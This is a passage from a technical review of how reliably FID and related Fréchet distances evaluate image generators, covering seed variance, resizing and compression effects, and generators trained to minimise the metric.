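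The strongly guided version of DiT shows why this matters when choosing an extractor. Stein and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set from their pairwise similarities. The table gives the average score over the ImageNet classes, computed from the DINOv2 features of 100 images per class.

| Images | Human error rate | Variety within a class | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
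|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | – | 15.9 | – | – |
| DiT | 28.6% | 14.2 | 2.80 | 79 |
| DiT, strong guidance | 33.0% | 5.6 | 17.24 | 99 |

Strong guidance made the images more convincing but removed more than half of the variety within each class. FID rose sixfold, while FD-DINOv2 rose by only 25%. FID's large increase is misleading if the goal is realistic pictures, but it is arguably the better warning that the output has drifted far from ImageNet. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 emphasises realism more than variety.

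Choosing an extractor by its correlation with human error rates can therefore favour networks that respond weakly to lost variety. This is a serious risk in recursive training, where images can stay clear while becoming increasingly alike.

Lost variety does not explain all of FID's disagreement with people. GigaGAN's images were less varied within each class than those of most diffusion models, and people found them less realistic than those of every diffusion model on ImageNet, yet its FID was lower than all but one of theirs. Participants also did not seem to mistake unusual images for fake ones. On ImageNet and faces, real photographs with rare features were no more likely to be called fake. Stein and colleagues found a weak link between rarity and being called fake on CIFAR-10 and bedrooms, which they traced to low-quality or computer-rendered images among the "real" ones.

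Asking people to compare whole sets of images would not easily solve the problem because, as Stein and colleagues point out, one revealing image can decide their judgement of the entire set. Automatic measures of variety also depend on the extractor. Stein and colleagues computed the Vendi score over 50,000 images from all classes together. With Inception features, the score was 89 for real images and 130 for the strongly guided ones, as if guidance had added variety. With DINOv2 features, it was 763 for real images and 672 for the guided ones.

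## Repeated runs: how much scores vary when the recipe stays the same

Training a generator starts from random initial weights, shuffles the training images and, for a diffusion model, adds fresh noise to them at every step. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce different networks with different scores, even with the same extractor and sample size. A researcher who trains only one network per method, or one per training round, can't tell this variation from a real difference.

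### Twenty-five networks from one recipe

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this variation by training several hundred image generators on ImageNet, using about 100,000 GPU hours. Their models, called SiTs, learn by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Each training step mixes each image with newly drawn Gaussian noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the image.

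The main panel consists of 25 networks of the same size, each trained for 400,000 steps. Each had a different training seed, the number that determines every random draw during training. Each network then generated ten sets of 50,000 images, using a different sampling seed for each set. The 250 FID scores averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

The ten scores of a single network had a standard deviation of 0.137 on average. The mean scores of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. Repeating the sampling reduces only the smaller of the two.

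Many published error bars cover only the variation from resampling a trained generator, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives FID intervals for fixed generators, such as 0.086 to 0.101, and warns that they leave out the variation between training runs. *ORCA* (2026) also resampled the output of trained networks, because retraining with several seeds required too much compute. *Can Deep Generative Models Reproduce Non-Stationary Gaussian Random Fields?* (2026) retrained each kind of generator with five seeds, and some of its measures varied more across seeds than when it resampled a single network.

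Sampling noise matters more with small samples, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. A standard deviation of 0.137 at 50,000 images would become about 0.31 at 10,000 and 0.97 at 1,000. With 1,000 images, generating more images would reduce the uncertainty more than training additional networks would.

### Where the variation comes from

To separate the causes, Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time while fixing the others, using 24 or 25 networks in each experiment.

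| What varied | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Nothing (all seeds fixed) | 0.047 |

With all seeds fixed, the networks differed only through rounding, because multiple GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. The weights still ended up about 5% to 6% apart, but FID barely changed. Sampling noise alone would give averages of ten scores a standard deviation of about 0.038, so rounding has almost no effect on the score.

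Dufour and colleagues conclude that training noise matters most, followed by initial weights and data order. I think the evidence for this ranking is weak. A standard deviation estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of about 14%, as large as the gap between the first two sources. When training noise and data order varied together, the spread was 59% of the baseline, less than the 77% for training noise alone.

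There is better evidence that the sources of randomness interact. A separate experiment combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. The initial weights with the best average score came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, so a researcher can't remove the luck by reusing good initial weights.

### Guidance, model size and DINOv2 features

| Score | Mean | Between networks | Between samples from one network | Relative spread between networks |
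|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, no guidance | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 1.26% |
| FID, tuned guidance | 7.42 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.67% |
| FD-DINOv2, no guidance | 708.6 | 6.11 | 1.27 | 0.86% |
| Recall, no guidance | 0.314 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.39% |

For the second row, Dufour and colleagues searched for the guidance strength with the lowest FID separately for each combination of training and sampling seed, which took about 14 FID evaluations per combination. This tuning halved the relative spread, but it also moved 8 of the 25 networks by at least five places in the ranking. For measuring drift, I would keep the guidance strength fixed. Retuning it in every round measures the best score each model can reach, which could hide a change in what the model produces at its usual setting.

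Ranking the networks with DINOv2 features gave almost the same order as ranking them with Inception features, with a rank correlation of 0.99. FD-DINOv2 had a smaller relative spread than FID, but this advantage disappeared for the largest model, where the median relative spread was 1.43% for FD-DINOv2 and 1.44% for FID. A smaller relative spread doesn't by itself make FD-DINOv2 better at detecting drift, since that also depends on how far real drift moves the score.

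Recall varied more between samples than between networks. It is computed from balls around the generated images, so a new sample moves every ball.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation. The team trained four sizes of model for two million steps and measured the spread in FID between seeds every 100,000 steps from 200,000 onwards. The standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. At the end of training, it was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.42% for the largest. Among the largest models, the run with the best seed needed about half as many steps as the run with the worst seed to reach the same FID, so a training method that looks faster in a single run might look that way because of the seed.

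### What the 1.3% rule means

Dufour and colleagues propose treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This is a sensible first filter, but a gap above 1.3% isn't conclusive either. That threshold is roughly one standard deviation for a single run, and a comparison of two runs includes the noise of both.

In the main panel, training and sampling noise together give a single score a standard deviation of about 0.46. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.46, or about 0.65, which is 1.9% of the mean. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3% about half the time, and by more than 2% about 28% of the time. About 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.27 points, or 3.6% of the mean.

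The paper gives thresholds of 1.3% in the abstract, 2% in its practical advice and 3% to 4% in the discussion of model size. The 3% to 4% threshold is the right one for comparing two single runs.

Dufour and colleagues also offer an online calculator for the error bar of a reported FID. At an FID of 15, the 95% interval for a single training run is ±0.38. By their formula, 15 networks would narrow this to ±0.1, although they give the number as 25. Estimating the difference between two recipes to within ±0.1 would take about 30 networks per recipe.

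Reporting only the best score adds a further error. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) follows an established practice of sampling from a finished network three times and reporting the lowest FID. With the sampling noise measured here, this practice would lower the reported FID by about 0.12 on average. Reporting the best of three training runs would lower it by about 0.37.

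These percentages come from one family of models, one training method and one dataset, so other generators may be more or less variable.

### Resizing and compression

Scores can also change with how images are resized, even when the network and its samples stay the same. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so evaluation code has to resize all images first. Shrinking an image by skipping pixels turns fine detail into jagged edges and false patterns, an effect called aliasing. A good resizing method prevents this by averaging over a wider area the more it shrinks the image.

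In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that when common FID code in PyTorch and TensorFlow shrank an image, it did not widen the area of pixels averaged to make each new pixel. For their reference, they shrank face photographs from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with the bicubic method of PIL, an image library that does widen it. They then resized the same photographs, and faces generated by StyleGAN2, in other ways.

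| Resizing method | FID of the same photographs | FID of generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |

A mismatch in resizing added more to the score than the generator's errors did. When the PyTorch method was used for both the real and generated images, the generated faces scored 2.75, slightly better than when careful resizing was used for both. Using the same method for both sets removes most of the problem, but the choice of method can still change which checkpoint looks best.

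Compression can have an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved real 256 × 256 face images as JPEGs at quality 75, and their FID from the uncompressed originals was about 21, although people could hardly see a difference. Compression can also improve a score. When Parmar and colleagues compressed the output of a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches, its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48. The generator had not fully learned to imitate the compression artefacts in its training images, and saving its output as JPEG added some of them.

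The same paper reports StyleGAN2's FID over three training runs for each of four ways of preparing the training images, which allows a small check on the 1.3% figure. If the reported ranges are standard deviations, they are 2% to 4% of the mean, so this GAN varied more between runs than the SiTs did.

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a library that resizes images correctly and supplies ready-made reference statistics, but the field has not settled on one implementation. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) uses clean-fid for its recursive-training experiments, with 10,000 images and the CIFAR-10 test set, and notes that its scores are not comparable with published ones. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* uses a different library and had to rebuild some of the reference statistics. For the common ImageNet benchmark at 256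 × 256 pixels, the evaluation enlarges the images instead of shrinking them, so this kind of aliasing can arise only when researchers prepare the dataset.

Standard code also leaves open how to choose the classes of the generated images. Some researchers draw 50,000 class labels at random, while others generate exactly 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *AlphaFlow* (2025) found that the balanced method lowers FID by up to 10% but barely changes FD-DINOv2. Random labels make some classes too common by chance, and *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) calculates that this adds about 0.11 to one generator's FID at 50,000 images, which would be more than 5% for a model with an FID of 2. Many papers do not state which method they used, according to *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025).

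### Seed noise between training rounds

Each round of recursive training trains the model again with new random draws, so the score would change between rounds even if the training data did not get worse. The table gives the change in FID that would exceed 95% of chance differences between two rounds. The calculation uses the standard deviation from the main panel and assumes independently trained networks, with one sample of 50,000 images from each.

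| Networks per round | Change needed, spread known in advance | Change needed, spread estimated from the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 (3.6%) | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 0.90 (2.6%) | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 (2.1%) | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.57 (1.6%) | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 (1.2%) | 0.43 |

With one network per round, repeating the sampling many times would lower the threshold only from 1.27 to 1.21. Training five networks per round would more than halve it. The standard deviation of 0.438 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.61, so the true threshold for two single runs could be from 1.0 to 1.7.

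The 31-point difference that Shi and colleagues found between two ways of selecting training images is far too large to be seed noise of this size. A steady trend is easier to detect than a single step. Over ten rounds with one network each, a rise of about 0.1 per round would be detectable if the noise is independent between rounds.

That assumption is doubtful, because if a model turns out badly by chance, the next one trains on its output and may end up with the same fault. If every round's chance deviation, good or bad, carried over in full, the standard deviation between repeated loops would grow from 0.44 to about 1.4 after ten rounds. Each round also generates a new training set, which adds randomness that the ImageNet experiments did not have. Training several networks within one round doesn't capture deviations carried over from earlier rounds, so a researcher comparing two fractions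 of fresh data should repeat the whole loop.

Reusing weights, by contrast, reduces the spread between runs. Some of the recursive-training experiments described earlier, including the image experiments of Khelifa and colleagues, do not draw new initial weights each round. With initial weights fixed, the spread between the SiT networks was about 0.26, which would lower the threshold for comparing two single runs to about 0.8. Scores may vary even less when a trained model is fine-tuned.

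No comparable study of the chi-squared proxy appears to exist. Khelifa and colleagues report repeated runs only for their ten-dimensional experiment, which did not use the proxy.

The percentages for FID don't apply directly to chi-squared values, because chi-squared values grow exponentially. In the earlier example with 10% too much variance in each of 2,048 directions, ln(1 + χ²) is about 10.3. If two training runs differed by 3.6% on this logarithmic scale, their raw chi-squared values would differ by about 45%. With only 1,000 images per set, sampling noise could be even larger.

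A researcher could measure the noise floor directly by training five or ten copies of the first-round model and computing the proxy for each with the same extractor and ε. This would take fairly little compute for small models of Fashion-MNIST. The researcher should measure the spread again in a later round, since a collapsing model's scores may vary more or less than a healthy one's.

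## Training a generator to minimise the distance

A demanding way to test FID is to train a generator to minimise it and check whether the images keep getting more realistic and varied as FID falls. The generator can also lower FID in ways that have nothing to do with realism. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise it.

Chen tested the extreme case by optimising pixels directly, without a generator. The pixels came from 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64, and were adjusted to match the mean and covariance of real ImageNet photographs in Inception features. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out photographs. KID was close to zero for both sets, although Chen had not optimised for it. Chen could adjust 6.3 million pixel values, with no constraint to keep the images looking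 natural. A generator has less freedom, because it starts out producing recognisable images and uses the same weights for all of them.

### How FD-loss works

Researchers long considered FID impractical as a training objective. A reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, while a training step usually handles a thousand or fewer, and computing gradients through all 50,000 at every step would cost too much. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using many images to estimate the distance but only a few to compute gradients. Their method, FD-loss, fine-tunes an existing generator:

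1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real training images' features once. Training needs no real images after this.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the original generator to get a first estimate of the generated mean and covariance.
3. Generate a batch of 1,024 new images and pass them through the frozen feature extractor.
4. Update the estimate, either by adding the new features to a queue and dropping the oldest, or by moving a running average slightly towards the batch.
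5. Compute the Fréchet distance between the updated estimate and the real statistics.
6. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce this distance, treating everything except the current batch as constant. Then return to step 3.

The running average tracks the mean m and the matrix of second moments M, from which the covariance Σ follows:

m ← βm + (1 − β)m_batch,  M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch,  Σ = M − mmᵀ.

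Yang and colleagues set β to 0.999. They tested the method on pMF-B, a small generator that turns noise into an image in one pass. Using only the current batch raised its FID from 3.31 to 3.84, whereas a queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89 and the running average to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 gave 1.22, which they attribute to outdated features. Outdated features can't be the whole explanation, because the batches in the running average are about 1,000 steps old on average, while the oldest batch in that queue is less than 500 steps old.

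### An FID below that of real photographs

The largest pMF model's FID fell from 2.29 to 0.72, below the 1.68 that 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score against the same training images. A score of 0.72 is probably close to the minimum for 50,000 images, because Chen and colleagues found a plug-in error of about 0.63 at that sample size. The validation photographs can score higher because nobody adjusted them to match the training set's statistics.

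FD-loss also turned JiT-L, a model that normally removes noise over 50 steps, into a one-step generator. Its single-step images had an FID of 292 at first. After training on Inception features, the FID was 0.77 and the images were recognisable. The training used no discriminator, teacher model or targets for individual images, so the Fréchet distance must carry much useful information.

Yang and colleagues checked the results with 17 participants, who cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, a participant compared two grids of nine images from the same class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Participants preferred the generators trained on three extractors at once to the original models in all three families tested. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. *FeaTok* (2026), a paper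 on image generation, therefore treats FIDs below 1.68 as a range in which the score no longer tracks sample quality.

### A ratio averaged over six extractors

Yang and colleagues proposed a broader score. For each extractor φ, they divide the generator's distance from the training images by that of the validation photographs:

FDr_φ = FD_φ(generated, training) / FD_φ(validation, training).

They then average this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer convolutional network), DINOv2, MAE, and two models trained on images paired with text, CLIP and SigLIP2. Real validation photographs score exactly 1. The best existing generator in their comparison scored 3.04, and FD-loss on three extractors lowered the largest pMF model's score from 6.87 to 1.89.

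The table shows how the choice of training features affected pMF-B. None of these models trained on CLIP.

| Training features | FID | Six-extractor ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

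Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse than in the original model, but Yang and colleagues report that the images had better object structure than those from Inception training. They judged this themselves from sample images, and the human study did not compare models trained on different features. The CLIP results support their judgement, though, since Inception training cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%.

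The six-extractor ratio has weaknesses of its own. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two-thirds of the original pMF-B's score, so the average mostly reflects two networks trained on images and text. It also includes the three extractors used in the best training recipe. Separating these from the other three gives a clearer picture of the largest models:

| Generator | Trained extractors, before and after | Held-out extractors, before and after |
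|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 7.65 → 1.09 (−86%) | 6.09 → 2.69 (−56%) |
| iMF-XL | 8.07 → 1.70 (−79%) | 8.72 → 3.20 (−63%) |
| JiT-H | 6.25 → 0.85 (−86%) | 9.07 → 4.44 (−51%) |

The held-out ratios improved by more than half, so the generators learned something that carries over to other networks. But the generated images are about as far from the training set as real photographs are when measured with the extractors used in training, and about three to four times as far when measured with the held-out extractors.

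### When FID improves and other distances get worse

When Inception was the only training extractor, the smallest JiT model's FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-extractor ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The ratio also rose for the two larger JiT models, but it fell for every pMF and iMF model. Some of the rise may come from the JiT models' switch from 50 steps to one.

*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided that complication by leaving the sampling procedure unchanged. It adapted FD-loss to models that build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. Training one such model on Inception features lowered its FID from 5.30 to 3.06 but left the ratio almost unchanged, at 16.97 compared with 16.76. Adding MAE and SigLIP2 lowered the ratio to 12.30 but gave a higher FID of 4.09. These results come from short, single runs.

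Yang and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised pMF-B, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one and training it to raise the Inception Score as well. FID improved to 2.09 and the Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-extractor ratio rose to 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem Fréchet hacking. In one experiment, they froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another, they trained the smallest JiT model on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

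### An extractor that changes during training

Gao and colleagues blame the fixed extractors, which have the same blind spots throughout training. To fix this, they add a trainable extractor to the three fixed ones. The generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance in all four feature spaces. Every second step, the trainable extractor learns to increase the distance in its own feature space, much like a discriminator in a GAN.

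The extractor could increase the distance by enlarging its features. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features so that the real ones have variance 1 in every direction, apart from a small ε. The distance then measures every change relative to the real variance, as the chi-squared divergence does. Unlike that divergence, it stays finite when the generated variance is twice the real variance. Without this rescaling, the smallest JiT model ended with an FID of 10.69 instead of 0.79.

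AdvFD lowered the ratio averaged over the three held-out extractors, compared with ordinary FD-loss, by 29% to 41% for the JiT models but by only 6% and 7% for the two larger pMF models. Freezing the additional extractor removed the benefit, which supports the explanation that this extractor has to keep changing.

Another comparison fits the hacking explanation less well. When Gao and colleagues trained ordinary FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, the average ratio on the three trained extractors rose from about 2.6 to 6.8, while the held-out ratio barely changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. If the generator had been exploiting the trained extractors, that average should have fallen. Unstable training seems a more likely cause.

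AdvFD's best held-out ratio was still 2.50, compared with 1 for real photographs. Gao and colleagues did not run a human study. They reported the held-out ratio when comparing design choices, and the final JiT recipe uses the settings that scored best on it. The held-out extractors were not used in training, but they may have influenced the choice of method.

### A test outside the feature space

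Medical images allow a check that does not rely on another feature extractor. Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, fine-tuned generators of liver and brain scans with FD-loss. They used the synthetic scans to help train networks that outline tumours, and tested those networks on real scans from other patients. The table gives the liver tumour results as Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

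| Extractor used for FD-loss | First liver dataset | Second liver dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (no FD-loss) | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Inception, everyday photographs | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| Inception, medical scans | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, medical images and text | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| MedDINOv3, abdominal CT scans | 52.3% | 64.5% |

FD-loss with MedDINOv3 features made the synthetic scans more useful for a task that no Fréchet distance measures, but with ordinary Inception features it made them less useful than training without FD-loss. The benefit is probably somewhat overstated, because Marshall and colleagues chose the best extractor for each dataset using the same test scans on which they reported their main results. The first dataset had only 15 test patients.

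### Keeping an extractor out of training and selection

The Fréchet distance is a useful training objective, at least with suitable features, but once a generator has trained on it, a low distance in those features is weak evidence that the generator's output is close to real data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the largest pMF model on Inception features and then uses FID to measure drift between the two versions. FID falls by 69%, which looks like a large move towards real images, but the CLIP ratio falls by only 12%.

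Anyone measuring drift should therefore keep at least one extractor out of both training and model selection, which includes choosing checkpoints, guidance strengths and filters for training images. Selection usually optimises the distance less strongly than gradient training does, but it can still mislead. Lee and Pak cite a 2025 result in which tuning a generation setting to minimise FID produced the worst image quality as measured by ImageReward.

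One held-out extractor may not be enough. In *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 11 models in which a generator produces a compressed code and a decoder turns it into an image. The generators had already been trained with FD-loss, and the researchers then trained the decoders on the same three extractors. The six-extractor ratio improved for all 11 models, as did the distances on the held-out extractors DINOv2 and CLIP. But the distance on ConvNeXt, also held out, got worse for nine of them. For the largest iMF model, it rose by 43% while the six-extractor ratio fell by 10%. A researcher who held out only CLIP would have missed this, so it is safer to hold out several networks with different designs and training and to report each separately.

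No comparable experiment with the chi-squared proxy appears to exist. In the nearest test, Marshall and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with a KL divergence computed in both directions, after adding an ε of 0.000001 to the covariances. The Dice score on the first liver dataset was 38.8%, below the 46.9% without any such training. Like the chi-squared proxy, this divergence requires inverting covariance matrices, but the two can behave very differently as training objectives.

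A generator that matched the real mean and covariance exactly would score zero on both FID and the proxy, whatever its images looked like. The outcome is harder to predict when the match is imperfect. The proxy is more sensitive than FID to errors in directions where the features vary little, so it might detect some images that exploit FID, provided the sample has enough images for the number of features.
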